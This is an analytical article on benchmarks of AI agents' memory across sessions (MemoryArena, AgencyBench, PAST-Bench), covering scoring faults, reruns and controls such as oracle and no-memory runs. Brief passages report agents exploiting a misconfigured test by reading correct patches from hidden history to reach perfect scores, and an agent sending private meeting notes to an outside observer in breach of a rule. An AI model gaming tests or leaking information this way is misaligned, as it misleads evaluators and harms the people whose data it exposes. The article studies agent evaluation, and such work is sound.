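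Some of the first subquestions also have too many right answers. In the search that led to Barack Obama, very many people meet the condition about degrees in session 1, and the agent had no way to tell from that session that it had the wrong person. A sensible memory system would keep several candidates or mark the answer as provisional. It was a mistake to store "Barack Obama" as a confirmed fact, and also to treat the first subquestion as having one answer.

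The final prompt repeats the full original question, so the session that decides success is almost the same test as the filter, in which an agent also got the whole question and a set of search tools. The filtering agent failed each remaining question at least once under those conditions. A tester can find out how much the earlier sessions contribute for a stronger model by giving it the final prompt with an empty memory block, which amounts to running the filter again.

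The search tasks still measure whether the agent's earlier work helps it finish a long search. Good notes can save the agent from repeating dozens of queries or point it to a document it would otherwise miss. But the final answer seldom depends on memory the way Emma's hotel does.

### Derivations from published papers

The mathematics and physics tasks are meant to take pages of work and reuse earlier results, unlike the short, self-contained problems in most mathematical benchmarks. Researchers at the level of a senior PhD student chose papers whose main claim rests on a chain of intermediate results. They turned each result into a question with a checkable answer and recorded the definitions and algorithms needed to justify it. They rejected papers in which a statement relied on something that came later. If a statement couldn't be checked, such as an assumption that something exists,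 they supplied it as a fact. Each task took 8 to 10 hours to prepare.

One task comes from a paper on learning from several sources of data at once. Question 2 asks for an upper bound on the error of an algorithm in each round. Question 4 asks how long one phase of the algorithm must last, with the note "Need to recall the answer from Question 2". Question 5 has a similar note about questions 2 and 3. These notes label the dependencies between results more explicitly than any other domain in MemoryArena does. They also make the test easier in one respect, because the agent doesn't have to realize that it should look in its memory.

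Sometimes an earlier answer serves mainly as a model for a later one. In the same paper, question 1 asks for the error bound of a simpler algorithm, and its answer has the same form as the answer to question 2, the lowest achievable error plus a small constant. An agent can adapt the first answer if it remembers it, but it can also derive the second from the definitions in the prompt. He and colleagues intend agents to reuse reasoning as well as results, so the similarity is part of the design, but success on question 2 is still weak evidence of memory.

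A model may also know the result from its training. In their reply to the reviewers, He and colleagues name the source of one question, a paper that has been public since 2022 and proves the result over about eight pages. The project page shows that the released data have a field for each paper's name, so a tester can check when each paper appeared and leave out those older than the model.

The agent might also find the result of an earlier question in the background text that can come with a later one. One published example of such a text includes two full lemmas. Checking all 440 questions for this is feasible but requires someone who understands the papers.

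He and colleagues could remove most of these difficulties by changing the problems slightly. For example, the tester could draw a constant at random in session 1 and omit it from later prompts, so that the final result depends on a number no model could have learned in training or derived. The derivations would then no longer exactly match those in the papers, and experts would have to check the answers again.

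### AgencyBench: tasks that build on earlier results

Like MemoryArena, *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has later tasks that build on earlier ones. It groups 138 tasks into 32 scenarios, each with one to five tasks in order of increasing difficulty. In one scenario, the agent programs the board game Gomoku over five tasks, adding features in each. A language model plays the user and gives the agent feedback on which requirements it has missed. A scenario takes 90 tool calls and about 1 million tokens on average.

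The later Gomoku tasks depend on the earlier ones, since the agent has to extend a game that already exists. But most of what it needs is in the code. If the agent can open those files, it can learn how the board works without remembering how it wrote it. Under the rule that files belong to the environment if they are part of the work, reading the code counts as a route other than memory, so the second condition fails.

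AgencyBench is designed to measure what agents can do in long, realistic projects, so it makes sense to leave the code in place. Of the earlier benchmarks it compares, MemoryArena lists only AgencyBench as having interdependent subtasks, but it doesn't count AgencyBench as a test of memory because every agent gets the same simple tools for saving and retrieving notes. The Gomoku scenario could test memory if the simulated user mentioned being colour-blind in the first task, before the game has any colours, and asked for coloured stones in the fourth. The code would not record that remark, so the agent would have to remember it to choose colours the user can tell apart.

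## What agents scored on dependent sessions, and how to read the scores

In the original MemoryArena experiments, no agent completed a group trip, and the best completed 12 to 13 percent of the shopping tasks. Agents built on newer models have since completed more than a third of the shopping tasks and some of the trips. The newer agents still fail many tasks, but their scores don't measure how much they forget, because an agent can fail a later session for several other reasons.

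### The original results

He et al. first tested four models with their full history pasted in front of each new session. They then ran GPT-5-mini (which the paper also calls GPT-5.1-mini) with nine other memory designs. Four of these search the stored history. BM25 matches words, embedding search matches meaning, MemoRAG uses a small model to suggest what to look for, and GraphRAG searches a graph of linked entries. The other five are Letta, Mem0, a graph version of Mem0, Mirix, and ReasoningBank. They use a model to turn the history into notes or other records, which in ReasoningBank are general strategies.

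The table shows the share of whole tasks solved:

| Model and memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full history | 0% | 0% | 2% | 13% | 30% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 12% | 0% | 7% | 17% | 60% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full history | 12% | 0% | 2% | 20% | 45% | 16% |
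| GPT-5-mini, BM25 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini, embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, MemoRAG | 0% | 0% | 22% | 24% | 40% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini, GraphRAG | 0% | 0% | 4% | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini, Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini, Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-5-mini, Mem0 (graph) | 0% | 0% | 15% | 19% | 25% | 12% |
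| GPT-5-mini, Mirix | 0% | 0% | 10% | 18% | 35% | 13% |
| GPT-5-mini, ReasoningBank | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% | 35% | 12% |

The average gives each domain the same weight, although there are 270 travel tasks and only 20 physics tasks. Solving one more physics problem raises the average by a point, as much as completing 13 or 14 more trips. Differences of a few points in the last column therefore mean little.

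In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79 percent of its purchases correctly but got all six right in only 12 percent of tasks. GPT-5-mini made 58 percent correctly with its full history and between 27 and 56 percent with the other memory designs. All of GPT-5-mini's scores are below the roughly 67 percent expected of an agent that ignores its earlier purchases and buys the best of the five products on offer. GPT-5-mini was therefore probably making mistakes that better memory wouldn't fix, such as buying before it had compared the options.

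In travel, the pattern is clearer in the soft progress score, the share of constraints met. GPT-5-mini scored 0.52 with its full history, 0.45 to 0.51 with the four search methods, and 0 to 0.36 with the five systems that process the history into notes or records. Condensed notes may leave out details the agent needs, such as the exact restaurant when a traveller wants to join someone else's dinner.

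External memory helped most in web search. Eight of the nine designs beat the full history, and BM25 raised success from 6 to 28 percent. He and colleagues explain that the record of a search task can exceed 120,000 tokens, so early mistakes stay in the context and useful details are hard to pick out. They also report consistent gains in formal reasoning, but their figures don't support this. All five systems that process the history scored below the full history in both maths and physics. Three of the four search methods beat the full history in maths, but by less than two tasks out of 40.

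None of the 13 rows shows an agent with no memory. This matters most for the search result, because the final session repeats the whole question. An agent with an empty memory might also do better than one that has to read 120,000 tokens of old searches. BM25 may have helped by bringing back useful findings, by keeping the prompt short, or both, and the published scores don't show which.

The other designs also took longer. GPT-5-mini averaged 74 seconds per session with its full history, compared with 90 to 133 seconds with the nine alternatives.

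### A stronger model with the same memory systems

He et al. repeated part of the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given its full history, the model completed 13 percent of shopping tasks, 6 percent of searches, 37 percent of maths tasks and 40 percent of physics tasks, but still no group trips. Its average success rate was 26 percent with embedding search, 23 percent with MemoRAG, 19 percent with the full history, 16 percent with Letta and 11 percent with the graph version of Mem0. The five designs ranked in the same order with GPT-5-mini.

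In travel, the gap between the designs grew. With the full history, the soft progress score rose from 0.52 with GPT-5-mini to 0.89, and one in five travellers' plans was entirely correct. The score fell from 0.35 to 0.15 with Letta, and from 0.24 to 0.12 with the graph version of Mem0.

Sonnet 4.6's travel scores are some of the paper's best evidence about memory, because the full-history run shows that the model can meet most of the constraints when the details are in its context. When it does badly on the same trips with Letta or Mem0, the memory system probably lost the details, failed to retrieve them, or returned them in a form the agent couldn't use. GPT-5-mini's travel scores are harder to interpret because it missed nearly half of the constraints even with the full history in its context.

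### Newer models and methods

*Beyond Semantic Organization* reports much higher scores with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model released in 2026. It also introduces a memory system called MAGE. The table again shows the share of whole tasks solved:

| Memory, with Qwen3.6-27B | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33.3% | 5.2% | 48.4% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
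| HippoRAG2 | 20.7% | 9.6% | 36.2% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| MemoRAG | 20.7% | 4.8% | 42.1% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| Mem0 | 19.3% | 2.6% | 35.3% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 11.3% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| MemoryOS | 20.0% | 2.6% | 33.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| SimpleMem | 16.0% | 2.2% | 35.8% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| MAGE | 39.3% | 15.2% | 56.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% |

Agents can therefore complete group trips. MAGE finished about 41 of the 270, and an agent given only the full history finished 14. The web search result was also reversed, with the full history beating all six existing memory systems, so the advantage that He and colleagues found for external memory may depend on the model or the software.

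The prompts changed as well as the model, and the new ones give more guidance. The shopping prompt limits the compatibility rules to words that literally appear in the product text, and counts a product as compatible if no rule mentions it. The travel prompt gives steps for handling a comparison with another traveller: recall the other person's choice, turn it into a price or rating to search for, and check every candidate. It also states that "previously planned travelers are provided as context." If the software supplied those plans whichever memory system was running, agents could meet many of the travel requests without using the system under test.

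*GAAMA* estimates that an agent needs memory for only about 9 percent of the itinerary items, the places a traveller asks to share with an earlier traveller. By the same estimate, the agent can copy 73 percent from the plan in the prompt and find the other 18 percent by searching the database. It still has to get the items that need memory right to complete the group.

MAGE also checks the agent's work and lets it try again, which can raise the score even if the agent never forgets anything. MAGE records every action and, when the agent finishes a part of the task, replaces the detailed record with a summary. A model then checks the summary and the underlying record against the instructions. If the model finds a mistake, the agent goes back to an earlier point and tries again, keeping only a note on what went wrong. Without the ability to go back, MAGE's success rate falls from 39.3 to 35.3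 percent in shopping and from 15.2 to 10.0 percent in travel. Without the checks, it falls to 32.7 percent in shopping and 10.0 percent in travel. In shopping, removing any one of MAGE's main mechanisms eliminates most or all of its lead over the full history.

The paper reports that MAGE's average advantage over the full history is 7.8 percentage points. This matches an average over all 701 tasks, which gives travel much more weight than physics. Weighting each domain equally, as He and colleagues do, reduces the advantage to 5.3 points. The gain in travel, from 14 trips to 41, is too large to be due to chance. The gain in shopping, from 50 tasks to 59, has a margin of error of about 11 points if we treat the two runs as independent samples.

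Two other papers report MemoryArena scores for new methods. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) presents DeMem, which uses a fixed memory budget to keep apart past situations that call for different decisions. This is close to the definition of causal dependence. Zhan and colleagues report that DeMem's scores are higher than those in their own runs of the benchmark, but the two sets come from different models and set-ups, so they can't be compared directly. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) also ran a range of memory methods and found low success rates for most of them, including zeros in shopping and travel. All the models in these published runs are small, mid-sized or several months old, so we can't tell how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

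### Progress and success can come apart

With its full history, Qwen3.6-27B made 76 percent of its purchases correctly, slightly fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 79 percent. Yet it completed 33 percent of the shopping tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 completed 12 percent. If every purchase had the same chance of success, independently of the others, we would expect

$$0.76^6 \approx 0.19 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.79^6 \approx 0.24$$

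Qwen's mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer tasks than Sonnet's, so Qwen completed more tasks without a mistake. Sonnet made at least one mistake in most tasks. Two agents can therefore have different success rates even if they get sessions right equally often.

The same effect explains how MAGE could complete 15 percent of the groups. It got 54 percent of individual travel plans right, and a group has about seven added travellers on average. If its successes were independent, it would have completed just over 1 percent of the groups. Some groups are evidently much easier than others, and an agent that gets one traveller's plan right is likely to get the next one right too.

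### Why success falls in later sessions

He et al. also measured how often agents solved each successive subtask. With every method, agents succeeded less often on later subtasks. He et al. interpret this as agents failing to keep track of the task over many sessions, but agents with perfect memory could show the same decline.

Suppose each session can succeed only if the one before it did, and an agent with perfect memory gets a session right 90 percent of the time when everything so far is correct. Its chance of being right in session $k$ is then

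$$P(\text{session } k \text{ correct}) = 0.9^k$$

This gives 53 percent after six sessions and 19 percent after sixteen. The figure falls because the agent makes an occasional mistake that carries into every later session, even though it has forgotten nothing.

More generally, let $r$ be the chance that the agent has the earlier information when it needs it and $w$ the chance that it then does the work correctly. If the agent needs memory in every session, the chance of success in session $k$ is $(rw)^k$. This curve depends only on the product $rw$, so we can't use it to distinguish an agent that remembers everything and works correctly 90 percent of the time from one that remembers 90 percent of the time and always works correctly.

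In practice, agents can sometimes recover. A shopping agent that bought the wrong soundbar may still pick the right wall mount by luck, and the final search session repeats the whole question. Let $q$ be the chance of success after a failed session and $s_k$ the chance of success in session $k$. Then

$$s_{k+1} = 0.9\,s_k + q\,(1 - s_k)$$

With $q = 0.3$, success levels off at about 75 percent instead of falling towards zero. A curve may therefore level off because the task gives agents chances to recover, or fall steeply because early mistakes can't be undone.

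Later sessions can also be harder in themselves. In maths, the last question is the main result of a research paper, and the earlier ones are steps towards it. Search tasks have 2 to 16 sessions, so only the longest contribute to the success rate at session 16, and these may differ from the rest.

Comparisons between memory designs are more informative than the overall fall in success, because the model and tasks stay the same. In web search, success fell faster for agents with their full history than for those with external memory. In travel and formal reasoning, where agents have to reuse exact details, it fell more slowly with retrieval than with systems that condense the history. Even in these comparisons, an early mistake will widen the gap between two designs in every session that depends on it.

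### When the earlier steps were right

One way to remove inherited mistakes is to look only at cases where the earlier steps were correct. He and colleagues did this for travel. They grouped the requests by dependency distance, here the number of links in the chain of requests that a request builds on. For each distance, they calculated how often an agent with its full history met the request, given that it had met the earlier ones:

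| Dependency distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests met | 48% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 15% |

The rate falls from 48 percent by more than two-thirds, whereas it would have stayed level if inherited mistakes were the whole explanation. The information was in the agent's context throughout, so no memory system could have dropped it. Groups in which the whole chain is correct are also likely to be easier than average, which should push the later rates up, so the underlying decline may be even steeper.

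He and colleagues conclude that agents find it increasingly difficult to reason over a growing history. That is plausible, but the requests may also differ in difficulty. A "join" request only requires copying a name, while a "relation" request also requires some arithmetic and a database search. If relation requests are more common in long chains, success would fall with distance even if the agent found every earlier choice equally easily. The analysis doesn't separate the two kinds or give the number of requests at each distance. They also write that success eventually drops to zero, although the lowest figure in the table is 15 percent.

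One such failure involved Jasmine's breakfast, which had to cost about as much as Rebecca's $48 lunch. An agent with the full history had the lunch price in its context, within about 20,000 characters of text, but chose a restaurant that cost $19. When Letta gave the agent a summary of about 3,000 characters that included the price, the agent chose correctly. Letta did worse than the full history on travel tasks overall, so this case illustrates one way an agent can fail but is weak evidence about which design is better.

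In the search for the Ghanaian doctor who sailed on the Copacabana, one agent identified him correctly in the first session. By the final session, its context had filled with material about shipwrecks. When asked for the doctor's name, it answered with the SS Edmund Fitzgerald, an American freighter that sank in Lake Superior.

### Handing the agent the right answers

He et al. also tried to approximate oracle memory, in which the agent is given the information it needs. They gave agents that had their full history the correct results of the earlier sessions and short, model-written descriptions of how to do the work.

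| | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Gain | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

This addresses both forgetting and inherited mistakes, since the agent no longer has to rely on its own earlier answers. Yet it completed only two or three more shopping tasks out of 150. A lack of correct information from earlier sessions was evidently not why it failed most of the others. It still had to open the product pages, compare the prices and apply the rules correctly six times in a row.

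The largest gain, about six tasks out of 40, is in maths, where an agent that gets an early lemma wrong can build on the correct one instead. The starting score of 0.26 is higher than GPT-5-mini's 0.21 in the main results, while the other three starting scores match, so some variation between runs may be as large as the smaller gains.

We shouldn't treat these results as a ceiling on what memory can achieve. In web search, the agent reached 11 percent when given the correct earlier answers, but GPT-5-mini reached 28 percent with BM25, which had only the agent's own work to search. The likely reason is the length of the history, since an agent may not benefit much from correct answers it has to find among 120,000 tokens of old searches. He et al. acknowledge that they could only approximate an oracle, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might need, such as skills it picked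 up in earlier sessions.

The two experiments therefore suggest that having the earlier information somewhere in a long context was often not enough for these agents. The experiments don't show how the agents would have done with a short prompt containing only the few facts they needed.

### Rerunning the benchmark

In August 2026, Zhan and colleagues reran MemoryArena to compare their own company's product, MemoryLake, with Mem0, embedding search and the full history. They used GPT-5-mini and all the shopping, maths and physics tasks, but only 30 travel groups and 20 searches. Three of the four methods also appear in the original results:

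| | Full history: original | Full history: rerun | Embedding search: original | Embedding search: rerun | Mem0: original | Mem0: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, purchases correct | 58% | 30% | 55% | 30% | 45% | 24% |
| Travel, constraints met | 52% | 53% | 50% | 46% | 24% | 27% |
| Web search, success | 6% | 10% | 23% | 10% | 24% | 15% |
| Maths, success | 21% | 13% | 25% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
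| Physics, success | 50% | 45% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Average success | 16% | 14% | 20% | 14% | 13% | 13% |

In travel, the original and the rerun agree well on both the scores and the order of the three methods. In shopping, however, the rerun's scores are all about half the original ones. The best method got 30 percent of purchases right, while picking one of the five listed products at random would get 20 percent. Zhan and colleagues avoid comparing absolute scores between the two papers, partly because the original isn't consistent about which model it used. Until someone explains the gap, shopping scores from different studies should not be compared.

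MemoryLake had the highest average success rate, 20.5 percent, and the full history came second with 13.6 percent. MemoryLake solved four more maths tasks, three more physics tasks and two more searches than the full history, but missed one shopping task that only the full history solved. In physics, MemoryLake solved 12 of 20 problems and the full history 9. The 95 percent intervals, 39 to 78 percent and 26 to 66 percent, overlap widely. The difference could still be real, especially since all the methods faced the same tasks, but Zhan and colleagues did not run a paired test and don't claim that the lead is statistically significant. The ranking in shopping also changed when they scored only 50 of the 150 tasks.

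No method completed any of the 30 travel groups. With so few groups, the true success rate could still be as high as 11 percent.

The rerun also uncovered faults in the scoring of web searches. When an agent gives no answer, the benchmark's software sends the record of the whole run to the model that grades the answers. The record is about 9 megabytes, too long for the grader to read, so the request fails and the task disappears from the results instead of counting as a failure. In the rerun, 23 percent of final searches ended without an answer. If an agent answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and leaves 23 blank, dropping the blanks raises its score from 20 to 26 percent. Zhan and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong to avoid this, but other published search scores may be too high.

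A second fault limits the final session to 30 searches instead of the 35 allowed in earlier sessions, and only the final session counts towards success. Of the 90 final sessions without an answer, 79 stopped at exactly 30 tool calls. Zhan and colleagues estimate that the fault affects success rates by one to four points.

Unanswered questions also made a large difference to MemoryLake's result on the full set of 221 searches. It solved 37 at first, or 16.7 percent. Rerunning the parts that had produced no answer raised the total to 59, or 26.7 percent. Two runs on the same 20 searches, with different limits on output length, gave success rates of 20 and 15 percent.

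Scoring every session provides more data than scoring only the last one. *GAAMA* scored each subquestion after the first, about 1,420 in all, and its intervals are much narrower. Its system beat Mem0 by 6.7 points (interval 5.3 to 8.3) and tied with two others. Its testers stored the correct answer after each step, so an early mistake could not carry over. But *GAAMA* points out that every answer is already in memory from the second step on. This makes its version closer to a recall test than the original.

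### Whether rankings carry over to other tasks

A developer choosing a memory system would like to know whether the best one on a published benchmark will also be the best for their own agent. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang and colleagues tested their 11 memory designs on questions about long conversations, household tasks in AlfWorld and 148 programming tasks from BigCodeBench-Hard, using three models. These are some of the results with Qwen3-32B:

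| Memory design | LoCoMo questions | AlfWorld | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 22.4% | 17.6% |
| Graph | 68.3% | 23.1% | 16.2% |
| Embedding search | 58.2% | 27.6% | 18.2% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48.7% | 21.6% | 19.6% |
| Further training of the model | 39.9% | 29.9% | 14.2% |
| Distilled strategies | – | 32.1% | 17.6% |

The graph did best on the LoCoMo questions but barely helped in AlfWorld. Further training was among the worst designs on the questions and second-best in AlfWorld. Across the nine designs that Huang and colleagues tested on both, the rank correlation between LoCoMo and AlfWorld scores is −0.24, and the correlation between LoCoMo and BigCodeBench-Hard scores is 0.41. With only nine designs, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and there is no sign that a good LoCoMo score predicts success in AlfWorld.

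Huang and colleagues call this a reversal, which is a little too strong. The design that won in AlfWorld distils strategies from completed tasks and can't process conversations, so it has no score on the questions. In programming, the graph scored best with both of the other models. Many of the differences are also small. Agents completed 43 of 134 household tasks with the strategies and 29 with BM25, a statistically significant difference, but Huang and colleagues don't claim significance for the strategies' lead over embedding search.

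Recall scores are probably a better guide to how well an agent will do its tasks when the questions resemble those tasks. AMA-Bench found near-perfect correlations between how many questions a memory system answered correctly and how often it helped an agent succeed, and its questions were about the same kind of material as the tasks. LoCoMo, by contrast, asks about conversations between friends, while an agent in AlfWorld has to find and move objects.

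Rankings can change even between two sets of practical tasks. *Beyond Semantic Organization* tested the same memory systems, with the same model, on DeepPlanning, another benchmark of shopping and travel tasks. DeepPlanning has no fixed order of subtasks, and its constraints, such as a total budget, often apply to the whole plan. SimpleMem was one of the weakest systems in MemoryArena's shopping tasks (16 percent) but came second to MAGE in DeepPlanning's (48 percent). The full history beat all six existing systems in MemoryArena's shopping tasks but came last in DeepPlanning's travel tasks.

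Changing the model can also change which method scores higher. On MemoryArena's group trips, HippoRAG2 scored 9.6 percent with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 5.2 percent for the full history. With a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, HippoRAG2 scored 1.2 percent and the full history scored 4.4 percent.

Huang and colleagues also ran their 11 designs on two parts of MemoryArena, using the small model Qwen3-8B. In travel, the model met between 2.6 and 4.0 percent of the constraints with every design. It could hardly do the task, so the scores don't show which memory design was better. In maths, it solved 9 of 40 tasks with the full history, 8 with a design based on linked notes, and 3 with the graph, which had scored highest on the conversation questions with all three models.

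The maths results show that two memory designs with the same name can perform differently. MemoryArena comes with a BM25 memory, and Huang and colleagues wrote another for their study. Both rank entries by matching words, but they store and retrieve the entries differently. The benchmark's version solved 6 of the 40 tasks, and Huang and colleagues' version solved none.

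## Controls that separate memory from general ability

An agent that fails a later session may have lost the information it needed, inherited an earlier mistake, or lacked the skill to do the work. Testers can tell these causes apart by running the same session several times and changing only what the agent carries over from earlier sessions.

### Four runs of the same session

In one session, an agent has to buy the cheapest stand that fits the user's television. For the no-memory run, the tester empties the memory store and blocks every other way to access information from the earlier session. The agent still has the request, the shop and whatever the model learned in training, so its success rate shows how often it can succeed through skill and luck without memory of the earlier session. In the memory run, the agent also has whatever its memory system stored and retrieved. Subtracting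 the no-memory success rate from the memory run's success rate gives the benefit of that memory system, or the harm if the result is negative.

In an oracle run, the tester adds a line to the prompt saying that the television is 75 inches. The agent no longer has to store or find anything, so any remaining failures come from the rest of the task, such as comparing the stands or working the checkout. The difference between the oracle run and the memory run shows how much a better memory system could still improve the agent's performance.

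The agent may also have bought the wrong television in an earlier session of the chain. To control for this, the tester needs a fourth run, which resets the shop's records and the agent's memory before each session to what they would be if every earlier session had gone right. With resets, an agent that has perfect memory and works correctly 90 percent of the time would stay at 90 percent, instead of falling to 53 percent by the sixth session. The difference between the results with and without resets measures how much inherited mistakes lower the agent's success rate.

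The tester has to decide how to put the correct purchase into memory. A memory system that processes the full log of a correct session still has to select what to keep, whereas storing only the answer removes most of that selection.

Resets can also hide flaws in a test. *No Reset* describes a pilot run, left out of its results, in which some programming tasks were set up incorrectly, which let agents read the correct patches in the project's hidden history. Agents that kept their memory between tasks discovered this flaw, remembered it and reached 100 percent success by the third task. Agents that started afresh each time never did, because each reset erased what they had found.

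Everything except the memory being tested should stay the same between runs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends matching the model, the task, and the amounts of context, retrieval and computation. It also describes switching off memory writing and reading separately. An agent with writing off can use old notes but can't save new ones, and an agent with reading off keeps saving notes it can't consult. If a system stores memories in the model's weights, a tester can't produce a no-memory run just by deleting a database.

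Testers can also alter a memory instead of removing it. *StateWise* (2026) compares runs with a single record correct, corrupted or missing. Deleting the record reduced unsafe actions but did little to restore task completion, since the agents still lacked the information they needed. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) alters the stored experience of four kinds of agent to test whether the agents use it. If an agent behaves the same way after a tester scrambles its notes, the notes probably weren't the reason for its success.

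### The share of the available benefit

The first three runs can be combined into one number, the share of the available benefit that the memory system captured:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{memory} - \text{none}}{\text{oracle} - \text{none}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds at a rate of 0.50 without memory, 0.66 with its own memory and 0.80 with oracle memory. Memory added 0.16 out of a possible 0.30, so the share is 53 percent. Another agent might have the same rates with its own memory and with oracle memory, but succeed at a rate of 0.64 without memory. Its memory added only 0.02 out of a possible 0.16, so the share is 12.5 percent, although a leaderboard would show the two agents as equal.

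The share is unreliable when memory has little to add. If an agent scores 0.76 without memory, 0.79 with it and 0.80 with the oracle, the share is 75 percent. On 100 tasks, that means the agent solved three more tasks with memory, out of a possible four, and one more failure with memory would lower the share to 50 percent. With scores this close, the oracle run could easily score below the no-memory run by chance, making the share meaningless.

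Even with a larger gap, the share is noisier than the scores it is calculated from. In the first example, with 100 independent tasks in each run, the 95 percent interval around 53 percent is about 16 to 91 percent. With 1,000 tasks per run, it narrows to about 42 to 65 percent. Using the same tasks in all three runs usually reduces this noise, because task difficulty then affects all the scores alike.

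The oracle can also be imperfect. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tests agents on questions about digital models of buildings. An agent with all the earlier user messages in its prompt had the right remembered facts 95.1 percent of the time but answered only 83.2 percent of the questions correctly. A memory system that scored 83 percent would have almost no room to improve over this oracle, even though it got one answer in six wrong.

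*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) examines the source of such errors. Its ordinary oracle gives the agent the relevant memories, and a second version adds which tools to use, their order, and where to find each input. The second version closed much of the remaining gap on practical tasks, so many of the errors must have arisen after the agent had received the information. The paper treats the ordinary oracle as the upper limit on what memory can supply. Using the second version in the formula would count help with planning as a benefit of memory and make every memory system look worse.

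A share can also exceed 100 percent. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave agents short written memories during browser tasks. Their oracle shows a helpful memory at the best fixed time for each task. They compared it with an agent that first tried each task without memory and received the helpful memory only if it failed. This agent closed between 96 and 101 percent of the gap, because it had two attempts and the oracle had one. In MemoryArena's web searches, keyword search also beat the approximate oracle. Testers should therefore publish all three scores next to the share.

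### PAST-Bench: the same session with retained state on and off

PAST-Bench (Xue et al., August 2026) is built around comparing agents with and without memory. It has 26 scenarios of seven to nine episodes each, 204 in total, and every episode is a fresh session with an empty context. Some episodes come before the agent could have learned anything, some teach it something, and later ones test whether it uses what it learned.

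In one scenario, the agent learns that outside observers such as Maya Ross may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the original notes. The agent is later asked to extract the action items from a planning note and share the note "with the people who should receive it." Maya attended the meeting, and the request doesn't mention the rule. In a published run, the agent Hermes sent her the note.

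The scenarios cover four capabilities:

- **Memory** (5 scenarios): recalling and applying a fact, preference or exception.
- **Procedural reuse** (8): repeating a technical workflow with several steps in the right order.
- **Information gathering** (6): looking up something that the testers put in the store beforehand.
- **Update** (7): using a corrected fact or rule in place of the old one.

Xue and colleagues run each test episode twice. In one run, the agent can use everything it retained from the scenario's earlier episodes, including notes, skills, saved files and searchable session histories. In the other, it can't use any of this. The prompt, tools, grading and random seed are the same in both runs.

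Xue and colleagues also include control episodes to test for other explanations of a gain. Some remove the earlier information, some add irrelevant or superficially similar material, some supply an outdated memory, and some point the agent to an incorrect skill or the wrong source. They accept a gain as evidence only if it is larger than these explanations could account for.

The table shows average scores over three runs with Hermes, first without and then with retained state:

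| Model | Memory | Procedural reuse | Information gathering | Update | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.51 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.53 → 0.90 | 0.52 → 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.51 → 0.83 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.57 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.42 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.53 → 0.66 |
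| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.85 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.46 → 0.80 | 0.51 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 → 0.83 | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.48 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.32 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.49 → 0.67 |

Every model did better with retained state in every category. But the models also scored about 0.5 overall without it, so most of a score like GLM-5.1's 0.71 has nothing to do with memory. The scoring formula partly explains this. With $c$ for how well the agent completed the task, $r$ for how well it recovered from failed tool calls, and $\sigma$ equal to 0 after a safety violation and 1 otherwise, an episode's score is

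$$s = \sigma\,(0.8\,c + 0.2\,r)$$

An agent that makes no failed tool calls gets $r = 1$, which earns it 0.2 no matter how badly it does the task. It can also get partial credit for work that needs no memory, such as extracting the action items from a note.

PAST-Bench has no oracle run, so we can't calculate exactly what share of the available benefit an agent's retained state captured. Since no run can score above 1, the share for GLM-5.1 was at least 40 percent (0.19 out of at most 0.48). The lack of an oracle run matters most for information gathering, where the gains are only 0.05 to 0.11 even though the answer was in the store from the beginning. Agents may have failed to look for it, or the tasks may be hard even for an agent that has it.

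The difference between the two runs can also mislead, because it can grow when the score without retained state falls. Xue and colleagues modified Hermes in several ways, using MiniMax-M2.7. One change made the agent consult its memory before any answer or action that depended on the past. The average gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, so the modified agent depended more on its memory, but it performed worse. Its score with retained state fell from 0.66 to 0.55, and its score without retained state must have fallen further, from about 0.53 to 0.38.

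### Checking that the agent wrote and read the information

An agent may do better with retained state for a reason the testers didn't intend, such as finding a useful file by accident. Xue and colleagues therefore also search the saved files and logs for signs that the agent stored the right thing and retrieved it later. Their evidence score is the average of five parts:

$$\text{Mech} = \frac{1}{5}\bigl(wp + ra + uc + rh + (1 - pr)\bigr)$$

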